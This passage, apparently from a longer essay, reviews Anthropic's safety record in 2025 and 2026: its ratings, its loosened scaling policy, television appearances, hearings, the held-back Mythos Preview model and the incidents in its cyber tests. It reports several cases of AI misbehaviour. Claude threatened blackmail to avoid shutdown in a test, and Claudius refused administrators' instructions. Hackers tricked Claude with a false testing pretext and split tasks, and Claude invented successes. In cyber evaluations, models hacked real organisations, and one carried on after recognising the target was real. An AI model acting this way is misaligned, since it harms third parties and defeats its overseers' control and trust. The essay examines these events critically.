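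Anthropic led in five of the six areas. The Future of Life Institute put OpenAI ahead in the sixth, risk assessment, because OpenAI ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a wider range of outside testers. The gap was small, as both companies got a C+, but the result is awkward for Anthropic because risk assessment is the area closest to the work of Graham's team, the company's best-known safety team. The panel did praise Anthropic's tests of autonomous research and scheming.

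Some critics in Goldman's profile wanted Anthropic to pay more attention to harms that AI is already causing, such as encouraging self-harm. The company's B- for current harms was the best of the nine, but the reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that this did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

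These grades depend on the graders' standards. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so the low marks partly reflect a disagreement about what AI companies should do. The ranking is probably more informative than the letter grades, and Anthropic came first in both organisations' ratings.

### Lin's test

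Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, gave Goldman the best test of whether any of this was serious, which was whether Anthropic would "put its business interests second" to legitimate national security concerns raised by its own policy team. Lin said nobody could know yet, and that if such a conflict arose in two years, different people might be in charge.

In mid-February 2026, less than six months later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reported that Amodei, still chief executive, had admitted the company struggled to balance safety with profits. A week later, on 24 February, Anthropic dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.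 Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, took this commitment to mean that if the company thought its tools had outgrown its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of TIME's report.

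| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Pause, with an exception if rivals lacked equivalent safeguards | Promise to delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| ASL-3 protections | In force | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher level of ability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Threshold for automating AI research | Doing all the work of an entry-level researcher | Achieving two years of AI progress in one |
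| Public reporting | Mainly reports on individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic reasoned that the danger depends on the whole industry. If one careful developer pauses while the rest continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and it doesn't. It makes no such promise for the hardest case, a close race with a careless rival.

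The old promise was also weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points to an escape clause in a footnote. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second let it do so if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The company had done too little to correct that impression while getting credit for it.

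Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They thought it better to admit the limits of a promise than to leave one in place that the company would not honour. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force an expensive upgrade or a pause. But they noted that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

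On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the lower threshold for automating AI research, though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to show how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. It had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, so it wasn't avoiding the subject, but the timing looks bad because it dropped the obligation just as it was becoming likely to apply.

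By July, the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause, and it told Anthropic to reverse its change. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took the findings to suggest that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. It is unclear whether Anthropic's example caused any of this.

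Anthropic's record on Lin's test is mixed. It gave up the Pentagon contract and withheld Mythos Preview from general release, and both decisions probably cost it money. There is no public sign that its leaders changed the RSP to overrule a particular warning from Graham's team. But they decided in advance not to promise to stop if stopping meant falling behind.

Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is. More usefully, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Amodei and the official responsible for the policy still decide whether a risk is acceptable. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on risks rivals are already creating, the board and the trust must approve it too.

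## Television and public hearings, November 2025 to October 2026

In November 2025 CBS's *60 Minutes* presented Graham's work to a general television audience. The segment started with the fact that Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to test their models for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. The correspondent, Anderson Cooper, asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman to make such decisions. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, as quoted in Rogelberg's *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (2026).

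Amodei spoke for the company and made the major predictions, including that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Joshua Batson, a research scientist who studies Claude's inner workings, presented an experiment in which Claude controlled an email account at a fictional company. Claude learned that it was about to be shut down and that the one employee who could prevent this was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. Anthropic told CBS that nearly all the popular models it had tested from other companies did the same, and that Claude stopped doing so after the company made changes.

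Graham talked about the damage a model could do. On CBRN weapons, he told Cooper that the abilities a model would need to help make a biological weapon are usually the same ones it would use to help make vaccines. A company therefore can't simply remove the dangerous ability without losing the useful one.

On autonomy, Graham said people would like a model to build them a billion-dollar business, but wouldn't want to wake up and find that it had locked them out of the company. His approach was to measure models' autonomous abilities and "run as many weird experiments as possible and see what happens". This makes sense early on, when testers don't yet know which failures to look for, but unlike an eval with a threshold fixed in advance, it gives a company no rule for deciding whether to release a model.

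### The vending business

CBS's example of a weird experiment was the vending business that Claude ran in Anthropic's offices under the name Claudius. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* explains the set-up, which Anthropic developed with Andon Labs, an outside AI safety firm. Employees in New York, London and San Francisco messaged Claudius to ask for sodas, T-shirts or tungsten cubes, and haggled over the price. Claudius then found a supplier and placed the order. People reviewed its purchases, helped when it got stuck and put the goods in the fridge.

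Graham said Claudius had "lost quite a bit of money" as a shopkeeper because employees kept scamming it. One member of his team got $200 out of it by claiming it had already promised a discount. Not all of its errors favoured customers, and another employee complained of paying $15 for 120 grams of Swedish Fish.

The team and Andon Labs responded by adding an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, who negotiates with Claudius until they agree on a price to offer. A customer now has to get a bad deal past two models, which helps only if the same tricks don't work on both. CBS gave no figures from before and after the change. The Wall Street Journal's newsroom machine still lost money the following month.

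The FBI episode took place in a simulation, before Claudius started work in the offices. After ten days without sales, Claudius decided to close the business, then noticed that its account was still being charged a $2 fee. It took this for theft and drafted an email to the FBI's cybercrime division, which was never sent. When the administrators told it to continue its mission, it refused and said the matter was now for law enforcement.

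Graham told Cooper that Claudius had "a sense of moral responsibility". A simpler explanation is that Claudius wrongly believed closing the business had ended its obligations, and then reacted fairly sensibly to what looked like a crime. Graham was more cautious about another incident, in which Claudius told an employee to look for it on the eighth floor in a blue blazer and red tie. He said the team was trying to find out why models do such things, but "we just genuinely don't know".

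Anthropic's summary of Project Vend, from June 2025, covers only the original one-store trial and emphasises how much the company learned about a "plausible, strange" future in which AI models run businesses. The broadcast showed a later version in three cities and covered the losses more openly. Neither account gives the total sales, the total loss or the number of tricks that failed, so readers can't work out how often Claudius made a bad decision.

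An experiment like this can show that a failure is possible and suggest how it happens. It can also reveal problems that appear only after days of work, and problems that nobody writing exam questions for a model would have thought to ask about, such as a $2 fee.

It is much worse at showing that a failure is rare. If one such business in 50 ended with the AI locking out its owners, there would be only about a 6% chance (1 − 0.98³) of seeing this even once in three independent businesses. Claudius also had little opportunity to lock anyone out, because people checked its orders and handled the goods. Its customers worked for an AI company and seem to have enjoyed fooling it, so its losses may be a poor guide to how it would do in an ordinary shop.

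### "Safety theater"

Cooper also asked Amodei about the charge that Anthropic's approach was "safety theater". Rogelberg describes this as the view that the company's strategy is good branding but offers no promise of actual safeguards. Amodei denied the charge, saying that people could verify some of Anthropic's claims now, that others would depend on the future, and that "we're not always gonna be right".

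This is a reasonable reply, but it is weakest for the most serious risks. Outsiders can confirm that a software flaw exists and can try to get past Claude's filters, but they can't confirm that a model would have helped a terrorist if Anthropic hadn't added the filters.

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Sharma wrote of having repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and said that the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. This differs from the accusation of theatre because it implies that the values are real but sometimes overridden.

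### The House hearing, 17 December 2025

Shortly before the broadcast, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. Republican leaders on the House Committee on Homeland Security cited the report when they asked Anthropic to testify (*Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). Graham testified under oath at a joint hearing of the cybersecurity and oversight subcommittees. The official record is the committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

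Graham said the hackers had targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. They had tricked Claude into believing it was doing legitimate security testing, and had split the work into pieces that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and that one operator with Claude could match a team of ten. The first estimate implies that one operator could do the work of five to ten people, so the second is at the top of that range.

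In his written testimony, he also described the attack's limits. Claude invented passwords and claimed successes it hadn't had, so the hackers had to check its work. They still made the main decisions, and the attack used no fundamentally new techniques. Including these details makes his account more credible, since a company that only wanted to frighten Congress could have left them out.

Yann LeCun had already dismissed Anthropic's warning. He told a worried senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", and said their aim was to regulate open-source models out of existence. But Royal Hansen of Google, which competes with Anthropic, testified at the same hearing as Graham that Google had found attackers using malware that called AI models during live operations. This supports Graham's general claim that serious attackers had begun to use AI, but not his figures for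 this attack.

Graham asked for three things:

- **Testing:** Congress should give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests Claude before release under a voluntary agreement.
- **Information sharing:** AI companies and the government need better channels for warning each other about misuse. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* led its account of the hearing with this request.
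- **Tools for defenders:** The industry should make its models useful to people who protect networks, and get the models into their hands.

He also argued for keeping advanced chips from China. When Anthropic later sent written answers to the committee, the third recommendation was export controls instead of tools for defenders, and Graham called the controls "the single most important structural safeguard we have".

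Democrats Shri Thanedar and Seth Magaziner pressed the witnesses about President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China. Graham told Thanedar that with similar computing power, Chinese labs could train models at least as good at hacking, and that attacks would be harder to detect. His best argument, made in his written testimony, was that Anthropic could catch these hackers because they had to use an American model on American computers. But export controls also hold back Anthropic's competitors, so the company has a commercial reason to support them as well as a security one.

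Magaziner's hardest question for Graham was why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham said the hackers had hidden where their traffic came from and disguised their tasks. Magaziner thought a request to find weaknesses in a network should be flagged immediately. But honest security staff make the same request every day, so blocking it would also hurt the people Graham wanted to help. The hard part is linking many innocent-looking requests to one operation. Graham offered improved detection systems in testimony but did not promise a detection time.

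Magaziner then asked what regulation would guarantee adequate safeguards in commercial AI products. Hansen described Google's voluntary framework, and time ran out before Graham answered. Graham's written testimony had proposed "light-touch guardrails" requiring the largest developers to disclose how they test for and reduce national security risks.

Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, said Anthropic had needed a human to find this attack and asked what would happen as AI replaced people in carrying attacks out. Graham said automated systems had flagged the attack and people had investigated it. He added that he was "enormously optimistic" about using AI for defence.

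Two other Republicans exposed a gap in his case for information sharing. Josh Brecheen wanted to thank whichever part of the Department of Homeland Security worked with Anthropic, and Graham couldn't name one. Dale Strong asked how much the department could see when somebody misused an AI tool, and Graham said he wasn't familiar with the specifics. Others at Anthropic may have known, but his answers suggest that his team did not yet routinely use the channels he wanted.

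### Mythos Preview: a model held back

Until spring 2026, Graham's public warnings were mostly about what models might soon do. After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview that April, the company had to defend its forecast and also its decision, which affected customers and competitors.

Graham later explained the decision on Fox Business. He said April was the first time Anthropic had seen a model that could begin to attack weaknesses in someone's computer or phone, perhaps to steal money. So it created Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to the model. Revell quotes Graham as saying this gave them "a head start patching and fixing" vulnerable systems. Graham called the project a major success.

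PBS News Hour's *Anthropic's new AI model raises fears about high-tech risks* (2026) reported that more than 40 technology companies, including some of Anthropic's rivals, had received access to the model. The programme, broadcast on 9 April, discussed Graham's suggestion that a full release could force software updates on a huge scale and eventually expose weaknesses everywhere. Its guest, Gerrit De Vynck of the Washington Post, said this was hard to judge because almost nobody outside the selected companies had been able to try the model.

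De Vynck noted that security researchers often warn a software maker privately before they publish a flaw, and saw Glasswing as part of that tradition. But some people objected that powerful companies were getting a tool they might use for other advantages, and thought Anthropic should let everyone else see it. De Vynck also raised the charge of marketing that had appeared in Fortune's profile, but said he was sure Anthropic's concerns were genuine.

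The objection is hard to satisfy. If Anthropic is right about the danger, releasing the model so everyone can check would cause the harm it wants to prevent. But withholding the model leaves the public relying on Anthropic and the organisations it chose.

Six outside security firms reportedly assessed 1,752 of Mythos Preview's reports and confirmed 1,587, or about 91%, as valid. This is good evidence that the model found many real problems. Anthropic's reason for withholding it depended on how easily it could turn those problems into attacks and how many of them a weaker, publicly available model would also have found, but the assessments don't establish either.

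CyberScoop, citing The Hill, reported that Graham and a colleague from Anthropic's national security policy team led a closed briefing for members of Congress. An attendee said that members of both parties focused on keeping America's lead in computing power and also asked whether the federal government was using Mythos.

### Standards on air, then a failure in testing

Graham appeared on Fox Business again on 23 July 2026. He argued that the whole industry should work with government on standards for testing models, so that people know a model is safe before its release. He said his team studied whether models would hack into devices, steal money, lie, or improve themselves faster than people could follow.

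The host, Maria Bartiromo, asked about the blackmail experiment that Batson had presented on *60 Minutes*. Graham called it a good indicator of abilities that were "just now becoming real" and said that models already did "weird things sometimes" when real companies used them.

On the same day, Anthropic began searching its own records for signs that Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had prompted the search by disclosing two days earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic found worrying cases within hours and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. There is no sign that Graham knew of these cases when he went on air.

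Anthropic published its findings a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude got into real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

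| Model | What it did | When signs emerged that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Got into a company's systems in four runs and reached several hundred rows of real data | Recognised this, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then talked itself out of it |
| An internal research model | Got into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

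Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that figure is not very reassuring, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of the incidents until July, though the earliest was in April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed either. Anthropic said the newest model's better behaviour was consistent with a pattern of improvement, but cautioned that three isolated incidents couldn't establish one.

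Claudius and the models in July's cases acted confidently on false beliefs about their situations. Claudius had mistaken an ordinary fee in a simulation for a real crime, while the models in July mostly mistook real companies for part of a simulation, with much worse consequences. This gives some support to Graham's weird experiments, since an inexpensive and rather silly test had shown a similar weakness well before it caused harm.

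Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That was too generous to Claude, because Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it was attacking a real system, which a misconfigured network doesn't explain. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that in this case the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

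By September, Anthropic had judged the models' behaviour in its own tests to be misaligned, saying they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It also recreated the Mythos 5 case as a simulation and tested two newer models in it. Both took harmful actions substantially less often, but still at rates the company found concerning. They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the result is hard to interpret.

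Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, said in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that if people give an AI a goal and let it choose the method, they shouldn't be surprised when it goes beyond what they intended.

Anthropic didn't mention the Frontier Red Team in its July disclosure, but cybersecurity testing is one of the team's main jobs. The incidents strengthen Graham's case for common standards, though they also show that the version he gave on Fox was incomplete. He talked about testing models before they reach the real world, and in these incidents the models reached it through the tests themselves. A useful standard would also have to cover how testers contain a model, who monitors it and how soon they must tell anyone it harms.

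### The New York City Council, 5 October 2026

The last coverage in this period was of a rare hearing of the full New York City Council, which the city called the first of its kind in the world, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). Anthropic reportedly refused to attend at first but later agreed, and *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) named Graham as its witness. OpenAI, Google and Meta also agreed to send policy staff. SpaceXAI responded to a subpoena but was not expected to send anyone.

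The council also heard from former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had made headlines the month before, said the companies worked by the motto "Move fast, break things, fix them later". Coxon thought it more likely than not that people would lose control of AI. The companies' panel said the companies were intensely focused on safety and their systems were already improving people's lives (Izaguirre, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, Associated Press, 2026).

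Local reporters weren't impressed by the companies. The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, asked about the chances that their products would kill everyone, and Clark (2026) took the headline *'I don't know'* from their answers. McDonough (2026) was similarly blunt in *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing*. "I don't know" is probably the honest answer, but it is a poor argument for leaving the judgement to the companies.

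The proposals before the council included outside validation of AI systems, which went further than the voluntary government testing Graham had praised in Congress. The federal government was moving in the opposite direction. In late September, Trump had signed an agreement with the companies that set out voluntary steps and, in Izaguirre's account, largely let them police themselves.

A legal requirement could make evaluators less dependent on the companies' goodwill, but a city would struggle to enforce one alone. It has few specialists and no classified laboratory for testing weapons knowledge, so it would probably have to hire the same small group of evaluators, who already have too little time with each model.
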